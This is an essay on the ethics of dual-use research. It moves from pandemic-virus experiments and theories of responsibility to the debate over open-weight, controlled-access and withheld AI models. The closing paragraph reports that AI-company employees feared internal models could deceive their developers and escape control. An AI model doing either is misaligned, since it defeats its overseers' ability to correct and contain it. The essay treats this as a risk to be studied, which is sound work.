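Uniacke describes a driver whose brakes fail and who swerves to avoid a group of children, foreseeing that the car will hit a pedestrian. Swerving is permissible because hitting the pedestrian is not part of the driver's plan. That reason would not justify using the pedestrian as a human shield to save the children.

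Nearly all well-meaning researchers satisfy the first three conditions. Experimenting on a virus is not wrong in itself, the flu researchers intended no attack, and any vaccine would come from their findings, not from an attack. The case therefore depends on whether the benefit is large enough, which does not depend on the researchers' intentions. As the philosopher Seumas Miller notes in the same collection, critics thought the experiments unlikely to lead to vaccines, and if they were right, the hope of a vaccine does not justify the work.

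Uniacke does not regard dual-use research as a typical case of double effect. The driver knows that the car will hit someone, whereas researchers often cannot say how likely misuse is, and misuse happens only if someone else chooses it. But she thinks the doctrine still offers some guidance. People who foresee a bad effect remain responsible for it, meaning they must take it into account and be able to justify causing it. They must also look for a way to achieve the good effect without the bad one. The driver should at least sound the horn. Researchers who could give vaccine developers what they need without publishing the full method would have to do so, even if publishing everything would do more good than harm.

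Forge rejects the idea that people are responsible only for what they intend. We commonly blame people for what they foresaw, and sometimes for what they should have foreseen. A railway guard who fails to notice an open carriage door is to blame for the resulting injury, because checking the doors is part of the job. Forge argues that scientists have a similar responsibility to look ahead, because science affects people so profoundly. He would ask researchers to justify dual-use work as if the harmful use were its main purpose, and would count only benefits that prevent harm. By this standard, a realistic prospect of a vaccine might justify the risk of studying flu transmission, but curiosity could not.

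### Whether the wrongdoer's choice relieves the supplier

If someone used the flu findings to start a pandemic, that person would have chosen to kill. The researcher might reasonably say the deaths were the attacker's doing.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known version of this idea. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, illustrate it with someone who throws a lit cigarette into a shrub and starts a fire. People tend to regard the smoker as the cause of the damage if the wind makes the fire worse, but if someone else deliberately pours petrol on the flames, they tend to regard that person as the cause. On this reasoning, a flu researcher might be the cause of a pandemic that began with a laboratory leak, but not of one that began with an attack.

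US and UK courts sometimes find that a defendant caused a harm even though someone else's deliberate act came in between. According to Cheung and colleagues, the courts mainly ask whether the later act was foreseeable, but they also consider whether it was voluntary, criminal or remote, and do not apply these tests consistently. Judges disagree about how precisely a defendant must have foreseen the harm. The same difficulty arises for researchers. Fouchier could easily foresee that somebody might want to misuse a more transmissible flu virus, but not who would do it or how. Requiring such detailed foresight would excuse almost everyone who supplies a dangerous tool to strangers.

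Cheung and colleagues also tested how ordinary people divide responsibility. They asked 90 people in the UK about a man who instructed another man to attack a woman, who died. On average, participants assigned 54% of the blame to the attacker and 46% to the man who instructed him. In later experiments, the two men's intentions affected people's judgements more than how directly each had contributed. This is only indirect evidence about researchers, since the instigator in every scenario had told someone to do harm. It suggests that people would blame a well-meaning researcher much less, but also that they do not put all the blame on the person who freely chose to do the harm.

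Uniacke proposes that people are accountable for another person's act if they can reasonably foresee it and they provide the means or opportunity for it. She compares two cases. In one, the Gestapo threatens to kill a hostage unless someone reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. Someone who refuses can foresee the killing but does not provide the means. In the other, someone takes a job as a bartender, knowing that even if they take due care, a customer will almost certainly drive home drunk one day. The bartender helps to bring about the harm, and so does a researcher who publishes a method that a terrorist then uses.

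A person can be accountable without having done wrong. Most people think it is acceptable to work as a bartender, provided one refuses to serve customers who are obviously drunk. By analogy, researchers have a similar duty to take precautions. This duty is stronger than a bystander's general duty to prevent harm, because the researcher would be supplying the means.

Seumas Miller turns this into a *no means to harm* principle, under which people should not foreseeably give others the means to do great harm intentionally if those others would do it given the chance. Miller cites Scanlon for similar principles, which rest on the same distinction between means and reasons that Scanlon used against the nerve-gas recipe. The principle has exceptions, such as arming the police. Miller accepts that an intervening agent may reduce the supplier's responsibility, but argues that the remaining responsibility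 can still be considerable.

The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin hold that a person can be complicit by knowingly contributing to someone else's wrongdoing, even without sharing its purpose, as *Making sense of it all* explains. According to *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, their conditions also cover people who are culpably ignorant of their contribution, so a researcher could not escape blame by refusing to think about misuse. This account fits a scientist who gives a method to a known weapons programme. It fits publication less well, because when a paper is published there may be no wrongdoing to contribute to, only a risk that somebody will do wrong later.

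The wrongdoer's choice therefore matters most after the harm, when people decide whom to blame and how much. It does much less to excuse a researcher who has not yet published, because the researcher can foresee that choice.

### Responsibility shared by a field

Scientists rarely produce a dangerous capability alone. The flu experiments relied on techniques and data from many laboratories, and each contributor could say that their part made little difference.

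Miller answers with an account of *collective responsibility*. Scientists act jointly when each contributes to a shared goal, such as understanding how a virus spreads, and relies on the others to do their part. They are jointly responsible for any morally significant outcome of their joint work that they could foresee. In Miller's example, five men each stab a sixth man once. Each is fully responsible for the death, although no single wound was necessary or sufficient to cause it.

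Miller thinks that someone who made a tiny contribution to a large project over many years, such as the sequencing of the human genome, may bear very little responsibility. Contributors may bear none if the harm was improbable, lay far in the future and depended on many other people's choices. This excuses most basic researchers. For example, the scientists who first described the structure of flu viruses would not be responsible for an attack generations later, but a team that deliberately made H5N1 airborne could not be excused on the same grounds.

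In many dual-use cases, a field is responsible for failing to take precautions. This is a more plausible charge against scientists than murder, and it suggests remedies such as training, licensing and common rules. Because the failure is collective, individual conscience may not be enough to prevent it. Miller points out that a firm may go ahead with a risky experiment because it expects a less scrupulous competitor to do so. University scientists compete for status and funding, and governments for military and economic advantage. A researcher who holds back alone may lose the discovery without preventing it, whereas under an agreement to pause, like the one in 2012, everyone who might gain from going first shares the sacrifice.

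### How much the duty asks

One objection to holding researchers responsible for what others do with their findings is that it asks too much of them. If they had to trace every possible use of every experiment, they would have little time left for science. Almost any finding can be misused, and scientists have no special training in predicting crime.

The duty would be unreasonable if it covered every conceivable misuse. Miller excludes trivial cases by requiring that the potential harm be very great and that the research provide a new means of causing it. Inventing the baseball bat would not qualify, even though people can hit each other with bats. Most scientists can use a rule of thumb to determine that their work raises no such concern, but a virologist trying to make a pathogen spread more easily needs to examine the risk more closely.

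Forge thinks that researchers should not publish a project's results openly if there is "some risk" that others will use it for bad ends. This goes too far, because almost all useful biology carries some risk. *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* reports that the German Ethics Council recommended a precautionary approach, which requires scientists to show that they should do the research and are doing it responsibly. The council applied this only to dual-use research of concern, where it is more reasonable. Even there, scientists cannot prove that nobody will ever misuse their work, only that they have taken sensible precautions.

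Miller and Selgelid concede that scientists may have had no realistic way to predict where the mousepox experiment could lead. Even so, researchers have to reconsider how their work could be used once they have seen a surprising result. They should therefore assess its possible uses both before an experiment and before publication, when they know what they have found.

The assessment has several parts. According to Miller and Selgelid, biologists are best placed to judge whether an experiment could produce a dangerous organism, security experts whether anyone is likely to use it as a weapon, and public health experts how many people an attack would harm. Researchers can answer the biological question and consult others on the rest. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reviewed eight codes of conduct and found that, under them, scientists should routinely assess their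 projects, modify them to reduce risks, and report the risks. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* adds that scientists should ask whether a different approach could achieve similar benefits more safely. For example, a flu researcher might learn something about transmission from a weakened strain.

How much researchers must do themselves depends on what others have already done. If a competent committee has reviewed a flu project's risk of misuse, the researchers may only need to check whether an unexpected result has changed that risk. If nobody has reviewed it, they should seek outside advice before starting, and having nobody to ask would be a reason to wait.

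## The view that expected benefits and harms should be weighed

Researchers who foresee how people might use a finding still have to decide whether to publish it. One view is that they should estimate how much good and harm each option would do and choose the one with the best balance. On this view, foreseen misuse is a reason not to publish, but the benefits may outweigh it.

### How the calculation works

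Thomas Douglas, the critic of scientific isolationism, examines this view in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection. It relies on *expected value*, an average of the possible results in which likelier results count for more. If someone wins $10 when a coin lands heads and loses $5 when it lands tails, each toss has an expected value of $2.50. Douglas describes a procedure with five steps:

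1. List the outcomes that each option could lead to, such as a vaccine or an attack.
2. Combine them into possible states of the world, such as one with both a vaccine and an attack.
3. Estimate the probability and the value of each state.
4. For each option, multiply the value of each state by its probability and add up the results.
5. Choose the option with the highest total.

In his simplified flu case, a project has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. If the scientist abandons the project, neither can happen. In expectation, the project would save 2,500 lives through the vaccine and lose 5,000 through the attack, an expected net loss of 2,500 lives. The scientist should abandon it, even though a vaccine is ten times as likely as an attack.

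An attack may happen even if the scientist doesn't publish, because someone else may make the same discovery. Withholding the work is therefore also a risk, and the scientist has to estimate how much publication would change the chance of each outcome.

The following example and its numbers are invented. A researcher finds a method that would lead to a treatment saving 50 lives a year. Publishing it would also raise the yearly chance of an attack by 0.05 percentage points, or one extra attack every 2,000 years on average. If an attack would kill 10,000 people, publishing would cause 5 expected deaths a year (0.0005 × 10,000), and the researcher should publish. If an attack would kill a million, publishing would cause 500 expected deaths a year, and the researcher should not publish.

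The expected benefits and harms are equal if an attack would kill 100,000 people. The researcher may know fairly precisely how well the treatment works, but this hardly helps with the decision if the death toll, which they know least about, could be anywhere between 10,000 and a million.

A third option can change the answer. Suppose the researcher could share the method only with vetted drug developers. This would save only 40 lives a year, because some useful teams would miss out, but it would raise the yearly chance of an attack by just 0.005 percentage points. The table shows the expected lives saved each year minus the expected lives lost, compared with silence.

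| Option | Attack kills 10,000 | Attack kills 100,000 | Attack kills 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | +45 | 0 | −450 |
| Share with vetted developers | +39.5 | +35 | −10 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Vetted sharing is the best option only in the middle column, but it is close to the best in the others. A researcher who cannot estimate the death toll therefore has a good reason to choose it.

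### What the numbers leave out

Governments and companies already use similar methods to choose between power stations or mining projects. The approach also fits *consequentialism*, the theory that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Douglas nevertheless considers several objections and asks how much the method would have to change if they were sound.

One difficulty with weighing expected benefits and harms is that no single scale captures everything that matters. Counting lives ignores illness. Health economists use quality-adjusted life years, which count both how long people live and how healthy they are, but leave out the privacy people might lose to new security measures after an attack. Douglas suggests using the best available scale and treating the result as an imperfect guide that other considerations can override.

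People may also distort the estimates in their own favour. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, warns that scientists may give too much weight to their own enjoyment of research and too little to distant harms to strangers. If several teams could each publish the same finding, the most optimistic team may decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. But intuitive judgements can be biased too, and Douglas points out that explicit numbers can make a bias easier to notice and correct.

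Calculating the expected benefits and harms of every experiment in full would take too much time. Douglas distinguishes between a standard for judging decisions and a procedure for making them. Scientists could follow a simple rule, such as ignoring misuse unless there is a clear risk, while a committee examines the hard cases. The rule would be good if it usually led them to the option with the highest expected value.

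Other critics think it matters how a person contributes to a harm. They might give less weight to deaths that an attacker chooses to cause than to deaths that the researcher causes directly. The method can include such a discount. But in the invented example, if an attack would kill a million people, the researcher could justify full publication only by giving each victim's death less than a tenth of the weight of a patient's. Few people who accept some discount for the attacker's choice would accept one that large.

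### When nobody knows the probabilities

The economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where people have good evidence for the probabilities, from *uncertainty*, where they do not. A coin toss involves risk, but a possible engineered pandemic mostly involves uncertainty, because there is no long record of such pandemics from which to calculate how often they happen.

Testing the technology does not remove this uncertainty. In discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts found it hard to measure how much AI improves people's ability to do biology, partly because laboratory work depends on practical skills that are hard to write down. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* adds that capability tests do not show how much a model would increase the overall risk of attacks, so it combines them with historical cases and expert estimates.

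In another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection, the psychologist Michael Smithson examines how such estimates can go wrong. People often cannot list every possible outcome, and they underestimate the probability of those they leave out. In a classic study about why a car might fail to start, people gave a cause a higher probability when it was named than when it was part of a general category of other causes. Similarly, experts asked about the misuse of a virus may give too little weight to methods nobody has thought of.

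Smithson suggests using this bias to find a range. One group of experts would estimate the probability of any harm, while another would estimate the probability of each harm on a list, plus a category for unforeseen ones. The second group's estimates would probably add up to more than the first group's, and the two results would give policymakers defensible lower and upper figures.

Experts are also too confident in the ranges they estimate. When researchers ask people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the right answer, the range typically contains it less than half the time. People do better when someone else proposes a range and asks how likely it is to contain the answer.

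Even a sensible range of estimates may not settle the decision. Suppose a regulator supervises research unless the odds against misuse are higher than ten to one. If experts put the odds between five to one and fifty to one, the regulator still does not know whether to supervise. Smithson recommends testing how the decision changes as the estimates change. This at least shows which estimates are worth improving.

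He also shows that having only two options can force a regulator into an implausible position. Suppose the regulator gives permitted research a score of 1 if nobody misuses it and 0 if someone does. A ban prevents the misuse but loses the benefits, so it scores in between. At odds of ten to one against misuse, permitted research has an expected score of 10/11, or about 0.91. A regulator who insists on at least those odds before permitting research must therefore give the ban a score of 0.91, which implies that banning research does little damage. Someone who fears misuse but also thinks bans do a lot of damage cannot consistently accept this.

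Adding supervision as a third option solves the problem. In one of Smithson's examples, the regulator leaves research alone if the odds against misuse are better than ten to one, supervises it if they are between two and ten to one, and bans it if they are worse than two to one. With these thresholds, the ban scores about 0.69, so the regulator can be cautious and still regard a ban as a serious loss.

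### Precautionary rules and their costs

Some people respond to uncertainty by adopting a precautionary rule. The philosopher Steve Clarke, also writing in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, distinguishes three types of rule that people call "the precautionary principle".

The mildest type of precautionary principle corrects a common mistake in weighing. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment bars governments from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A second type, found in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, places the burden of proof on those who propose a risky activity. The strongest type replaces weighing altogether. Under a declaration by a 1994 European conference on the seas, even a small doubt about safety is enough to stop an activity if the worst case is serious enough.

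Clarke's main objection to the strong type is that it can forbid every option. A country short of energy could build nuclear plants and risk an accident, burn more fossil fuel and worsen climate change, or ask people to use less power and risk unrest. Dual-use research often presents the same difficulty. Publishing a flu study might help an attacker, but suppressing it might leave the world without a vaccine when a similar virus emerges naturally, so a strong rule applied to both risks would forbid both publishing the study and suppressing it.

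People seldom notice this because they apply the rule only to the danger they have in mind. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Clarke cites an estimate that the switch caused 350 extra road deaths by the end of the year, more than the 266 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. Fear of bioterrorism could similarly distract people from the less visible deaths caused by delaying a treatment.

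Defenders of strong precaution can reply that the rule should apply only to risks above a threshold. Clarke answers that if the threshold is too high, the rule will not cover many of the dangers it was meant for, and if it is too low, the rule will again forbid everything. When the probabilities are unknown, nobody can be confident of having set the threshold correctly.

In 2011 Frida Kuhlau and three co-authors proposed a precautionary principle for dual-use biology. It would oblige the scientific community to take precautions whenever there is "serious and credible concern" that legitimate research threatens human health and security. Clarke finds this too vague. If it means only that serious risks need serious remedies, ordinary weighing of benefits and harms already implies this. If it means that research must stop until scientists have met every concern, it has the same problems as other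 strong precautionary rules.

Clarke also considers a third reading, in which the principle serves as a reminder to scientists not to overlook misuse, but he asks whether they need one. Douglas observed that most funders and ethics committees ignored misuse, which suggests that scientists do need the reminder. On this reading, the principle would help them weigh benefits and harms properly but would not give them a rule for when to stop.

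The calculation can also account for caution. Publishing a finding that is equally likely to do great good or equally great harm has an expected value of zero, the same as withholding it. Many people would still withhold it to avoid the possible disaster. Douglas notes that the method can reflect this preference by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. To be consistent, the researcher must then give the same extra weight to a natural pandemic that publication might have prevented.

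### Who must act, and who else has the finding

Evans accepts that the probability and size of benefits and harms matter, but argues that the usual account neglects the social setting in which people use research. A finding has *relational* value when its benefits depend on many people working towards the same goal. A flu study can save lives only if companies develop and manufacture a vaccine, regulators check it, and health workers distribute it. Evans doubts that a new vaccine would reach the poorer countries where pandemic strains are most likely to arise, or that manufacturers could make enough of it.

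This can greatly reduce the expected benefit. In the invented example, the treatment would save 50 lives a year if a company made it. If the chance of that is only 40%, the expected benefit falls to 20 lives a year, and the number of deaths from an attack at which publication breaks even falls from 100,000 to 40,000.

A supporter of weighing could reply that the calculation can include this as another probability. Evans agrees that it could with enough information, but he objects to treating the behaviour of institutions as a matter of chance, because people can change it. A government might save more lives by building vaccine factories than by allowing one more paper to appear, and it could reduce the damage from misuse by improving disease surveillance and forensic science. The options being weighed should therefore include such measures as well as publishing or withholding research.

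Other benefits are *positional*, meaning that they depend on someone else lacking something. Evans gives the example of security from biological attack, which depends partly on potential attackers being unable to carry one out. The value of a finding can therefore depend on who else has it. For example, once attackers know which strain of a virus escapes existing vaccines, health officials still need the information, but the public may be less safe than if nobody had discovered it.

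The value of sharing a finding depends on who would receive it and who already has it, so researchers cannot assign it a fixed value and multiply that by the number of readers. Giving it to ten vaccine developers may do more good than harm, while giving it to everyone may do the reverse. If the likely attackers already have the finding, withholding it mainly keeps it from defenders. The same reasoning underlies the idea of *marginal risk*, which is central to disputes about releasing AI models.

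Evans also points out that danger can build up across a field. Researchers in synthetic biology design and build biological parts, and their standard components and simpler methods let less skilled people do more. Each paper might add so little risk that its benefits easily outweigh it, even if the papers together make a serious attack much easier. Funders and governments are better placed than individual authors to weigh that combined effect.

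### Kitcher's case for silence without a ban

The philosopher Philip Kitcher's main argument, in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), concerns research that harms people by changing what others believe about them, rather than by giving someone the means to attack. In *Unacceptable Images*, he also imagines research showing how to cook broccoli, bananas and bluefish into something more destructive than an atomic bomb. He thinks that even people who believe science should be free of moral interference might agree not to pursue it.

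Kitcher considers a group whose members have worse lives than other people, partly because society used to think them naturally inferior. Most people now reject that belief in public, but some still hold it privately. Scientists propose to study whether members of the group are naturally less suited to a certain role, such as a demanding profession. Kitcher argues that they should not do so if five conditions hold:

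- Evidence of inferiority would revive the old belief, while evidence of equality would do little to weaken it.
- If the belief revived, the group's lives would get worse, for example because governments would cut programmes that help them.
- People tend to think the evidence for inferiority is stronger than it is.
- The research will probably be inconclusive, so that a careful reader would give the claim a probability of about 50%.
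- The bias is so strong that most people would treat such evidence as almost conclusive.

Under these conditions, the research would probably harm the group and has no real chance of helping it. Kitcher looks at the expected effect on people who are already worse off, rather than adding up everyone's gains and losses.

He suspects that some research into race, sex and ability meets all five conditions. As evidence for the bias, he sees a history of scientists repeatedly accepting claims of natural inequality until critics exposed their flaws, from nineteenth-century skull measurements to modern heritability studies. He admits that showing the political effects would require detailed sociological work.

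One objection is that the same reasoning would have silenced Galileo and Darwin, whose ideas also threatened what people valued. Kitcher replies that they faced a strong bias against their conclusions, whereas bias often favours people who claim to have found natural inequalities. Another objection is that exceptions would gradually undermine free inquiry. He answers that scientists could refrain from research only in clear cases and favour free inquiry when in doubt.

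Kitcher thinks the argument follows from the value Mill placed on individual freedom (Eigi 2012, *Two Millian Arguments*), though it may seem an odd one for an admirer of Mill. Mill wanted people to be able to choose and pursue their own idea of a good life, and research that revives old prejudices can make this harder for the targets of those prejudices.

Kitcher nevertheless opposes a ban. People would suspect the government of hiding an unpleasant truth, and those who defied the ban could present themselves as heirs of Galileo. The prejudice would probably grow stronger than if the research had gone ahead. He thinks withdrawing public funding would backfire in much the same way. Mercer notes in *Why Scholars Won’t Research Group Differences* that Kitcher concluded only that scientists should refrain from the research, not that universities should discourage it or governments ban it.

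This position is compatible with Scanlon's principle, which limits the reasons a state may act on but not the reasons scientists may consider when choosing projects.

However, Kitcher doubts that appeals to conscience will work, because the scientists most attracted to such research are likely to believe that their methods are better than past ones, and so to deny that his conditions apply. He also concedes that publishing his argument might provoke a backlash. He hopes instead that studying past failures will show when open debate leads people towards the truth and when prejudice prevents it.

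His objection to bans applies less well to dangerous methods. A ban on research into group differences backfires because it seems to confirm the belief that causes the harm. A ban on publishing a toxin's genetic sequence might draw attention to the toxin, but it would not give anyone the sequence.

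## The rival views on releasing AI models

AI developers weigh the same kinds of benefit and harm as virologists, but they also have to decide how other people may use their models. Some people think developers should normally publish a model's weights. Others want developers to keep the weights private and let people use the model under certain conditions. A third group thinks some models are too dangerous to release at all.

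### The case for open weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defends open weights. Anyone who has the weights can inspect the model, adapt it to a new language or task, and run it without sending private data to the developer. Outside researchers can look for faults that the developer missed, and can repeat an experiment years later even if the developer has retired the model. Users can also decide what the model should refuse to do, a decision that the developer of a closed model makes for everyone.

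These benefits have limits. Researchers who want to know where a model's bias came from also need its training data, which most developers of open models withhold. Open weights may increase competition among firms that build products on a model, but they are unlikely to do much to reduce the dominance of a few companies in chips and computing.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies added a security argument in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses. They also say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that if only a few companies have the best models, a breach at one of them could do enormous damage.

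### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues think that critics of open weights should have to show *marginal risk*, meaning the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. For example, if an open language model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but the same information is on the internet, the model's answer does not by itself show that the release made an attack more likely.

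Their test has six steps. One of their examples is the use of image generators to make sexual pictures of people without their consent:

1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out. The culprits are typically individuals or online groups who target public figures or people they know.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People already used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
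3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the pictures, and a non-profit organisation coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and the result is much easier for a beginner to use than Photoshop.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. The models can run on a phone, so nobody can stop them spreading, but platforms and police can act against versions made for this purpose.
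6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models had considerably increased this risk. They also reviewed seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found that six had not completed every step. Those six might still have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models made it worse.

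In 2024 they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because attackers already had tools for this. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Models such as Mythos have since made that assumption doubtful. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

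The result of the test also depends heavily on what a new model is compared with. If every developer compares its new model with those people can already download, each release may seem to add little risk even if the releases together add a great deal. Evans gave a similar warning about papers in synthetic biology.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. It does not compare the risk with the benefits or include what people lose if the developer withholds the weights. It also cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

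### The problem of biology

Biology is the hardest case for supporters of open weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes banning open-weight models and regards those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. But in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he rejected the letter's claim that broad access favours defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Unlike a closed model, an open one would remain available to attackers during those years.

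Nageswaran, in *Open weight AI has already diffused across the world*, also opposes a general ban, arguing that it could not recall existing copies, would mostly affect honest users, and would return power to a few large firms. Nageswaran thinks security improvements can deal with most harms but not an engineered pandemic, and so makes an exception for biology.

Supporters of open weights often reply that the dangerous information is already public. Nageswaran accepts this, but thinks the difficulty of using the information protected people. A model can stand in for an experienced mentor and help a novice work out why a step has failed. Kapoor and colleagues likewise suspected that information was not the main barrier to an attack, but they took this as a reason to doubt that language models added much risk. They therefore disagree with Nageswaran about how much a model helps with the practical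 work, and comparing its answers with a web search cannot settle that.

### US policy since 2024

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, tried to determine whether open weights do more harm than good. It concluded in *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* that models were changing too quickly for anyone to tell.

The government has since favoured open weights without resolving that uncertainty. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported in August that a new voluntary review of advanced models before release would cover only closed ones, "at least for now". In November a White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support" for open-weight models. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* attributes this support to the cheaper, more dependable options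 these models give start-ups. Competition with China, which makes most of the leading open models, is another motive. These economic and strategic reasons do not show that the marginal risk is low.

The resulting policy is lopsided because the government was stricter with GPT-5.6, a closed model whose launch it had asked OpenAI to limit, than with open models, which nobody can withdraw after release. The defence that open models are less capable justifies a short exemption at most if they are only months behind. Some officials have also considered restricting open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

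### The case for controlled access

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, made the main argument for controlled access in *Structured access*. Model weights are both information that people can copy and a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild it. Some biology laboratories similarly keep their DNA-making equipment to themselves, screen each request and make the DNA to order.

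Shevlane thinks redaction works badly for practical knowledge, because there is no "sweet spot" at which people know enough to do good but not enough to do harm. Microsoft researchers tried to find one with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive replies. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it.

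Controlled access lets a developer permit some uses of a model and forbid others. OpenAI allowed customers of its GPT-3 language models to extract keywords from a text, banned spam, and judged more sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. The strongest argument for this approach is that the developer does not have to foresee every misuse before release, because it can remove a capability that turns out to be harmful.

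Outside researchers would lose some freedom if a developer withheld a model's weights. Shevlane suggests they could send the developer a program for analysing the model, and the developer could run it and return the results. This would preserve some outside scrutiny, but researchers would need the developer's cooperation to find its mistakes.

Monitoring also has limits. Kapoor and colleagues point out that someone who asks a model to find a software flaw may want to repair it or exploit it, and the request may look the same either way.

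A more fundamental objection is that controlled access gives a few companies power over an important technology while they profit from selling it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, fear safety rules will protect the largest firms from competitors.

Shevlane replies that publishing the weights does not distribute power as widely as it seems to. People who download a model can use it freely, but they have no say in how others use it. If a community agreed on rules for a model, anyone with a copy could ignore them. Some tools also mainly help people who are already powerful. If everyone could buy handcuffs, the police would still have the authority to make arrests. An employer can use AI to monitor staff, who cannot make the employer submit to the same monitoring.

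Open weights may fail to spread power, as this reply shows, but it does not follow that developers should have that power. Shevlane accepts that governments or independent bodies may need to set the rules for access.

Critics can question the motives of either side. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed model that was among the most advanced available. Nvidia also benefits when more organisations run their own models, because they need chips. Anthropic, which declined to sign, earns its revenue from closed models. OpenAI does too, but it signed a few days later along with Google, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

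### Openness in tiers

Developers could also decide how open to be with each model. In *Beyond the Binary*, written in 2025 and reissued in February 2026, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes that openness should increase as developers demonstrate safety. Developers could still publish the weights of most models. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only vetted researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank restricts access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment, without obtaining its weights.

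The tiered approach differs from Kapoor and colleagues' mainly in requiring developers to show that they can manage the risk of a release, rather than requiring critics to show that the release would add risk. When nobody has good evidence, the tiered approach therefore favours withholding the model, while Kapoor and colleagues' approach favours releasing it.

Tiers can also lead to more openness. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that the government protect US developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the developers would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

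Vetting is less secure for downloads than for controlled access, because one careless or dishonest researcher could pass on a copy. The tiers also need to apply to every developer, because one developer's caution does not stop another from releasing a model. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Anthropic, which in 2025 kept its Opus 4 model closed and flagged a potentially high risk that it could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the weights of a model that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure this risk, so the higher scores do not show that DeepSeek's model was equally dangerous.

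### The case for not releasing some models

The Centre for Future Generations also asks whether some future models will be too dangerous for any tier. Newman, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had already argued in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025) that developers and governments must be prepared to refuse a release. They start from a promise that leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the companies could adequately reduce them. If a model crosses such a threshold and no safeguard is good enough, the developer should not release it.

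Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) explain how to set the thresholds in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They too consider marginal risk, recommending that developers compare a model with a suitable base case to tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one. They also recommend leaving a margin of safety, because developers' estimates may be wrong. They prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds now to exact ones set after a disaster.

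The best argument against both releasing open weights and offering closed models with safeguards is that either approach can fail irreversibly. Nobody can recall open weights, and a criminal who gets around a closed model's safeguards may cause a catastrophe before the developer notices. Newman and colleagues add that private companies should not be the only judges of what is safe enough, just as food and drug manufacturers are not the only judges of their products' safety.

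Companies approaching their thresholds had mostly added safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro although the model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic released Opus 4 with extra protections. These releases are consistent with the Seoul promise if the protections were adequate, but the companies judged that themselves.

By 2026, some people inside the AI companies supported withholding models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some people in the debate wanted to keep such models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models* (Fiegerman,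 2026) reported that Amodei had called in June for mandatory outside testing and for a government power to block models with unacceptable risks. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, proposing 20-year prison terms for people who develop superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

These people do not all fear the same danger. The employees mostly worried that models would deceive their developers and escape control, which is malfunction rather than misuse. If they are right, training or using the model may be dangerous even if no outsider ever gets access to it.

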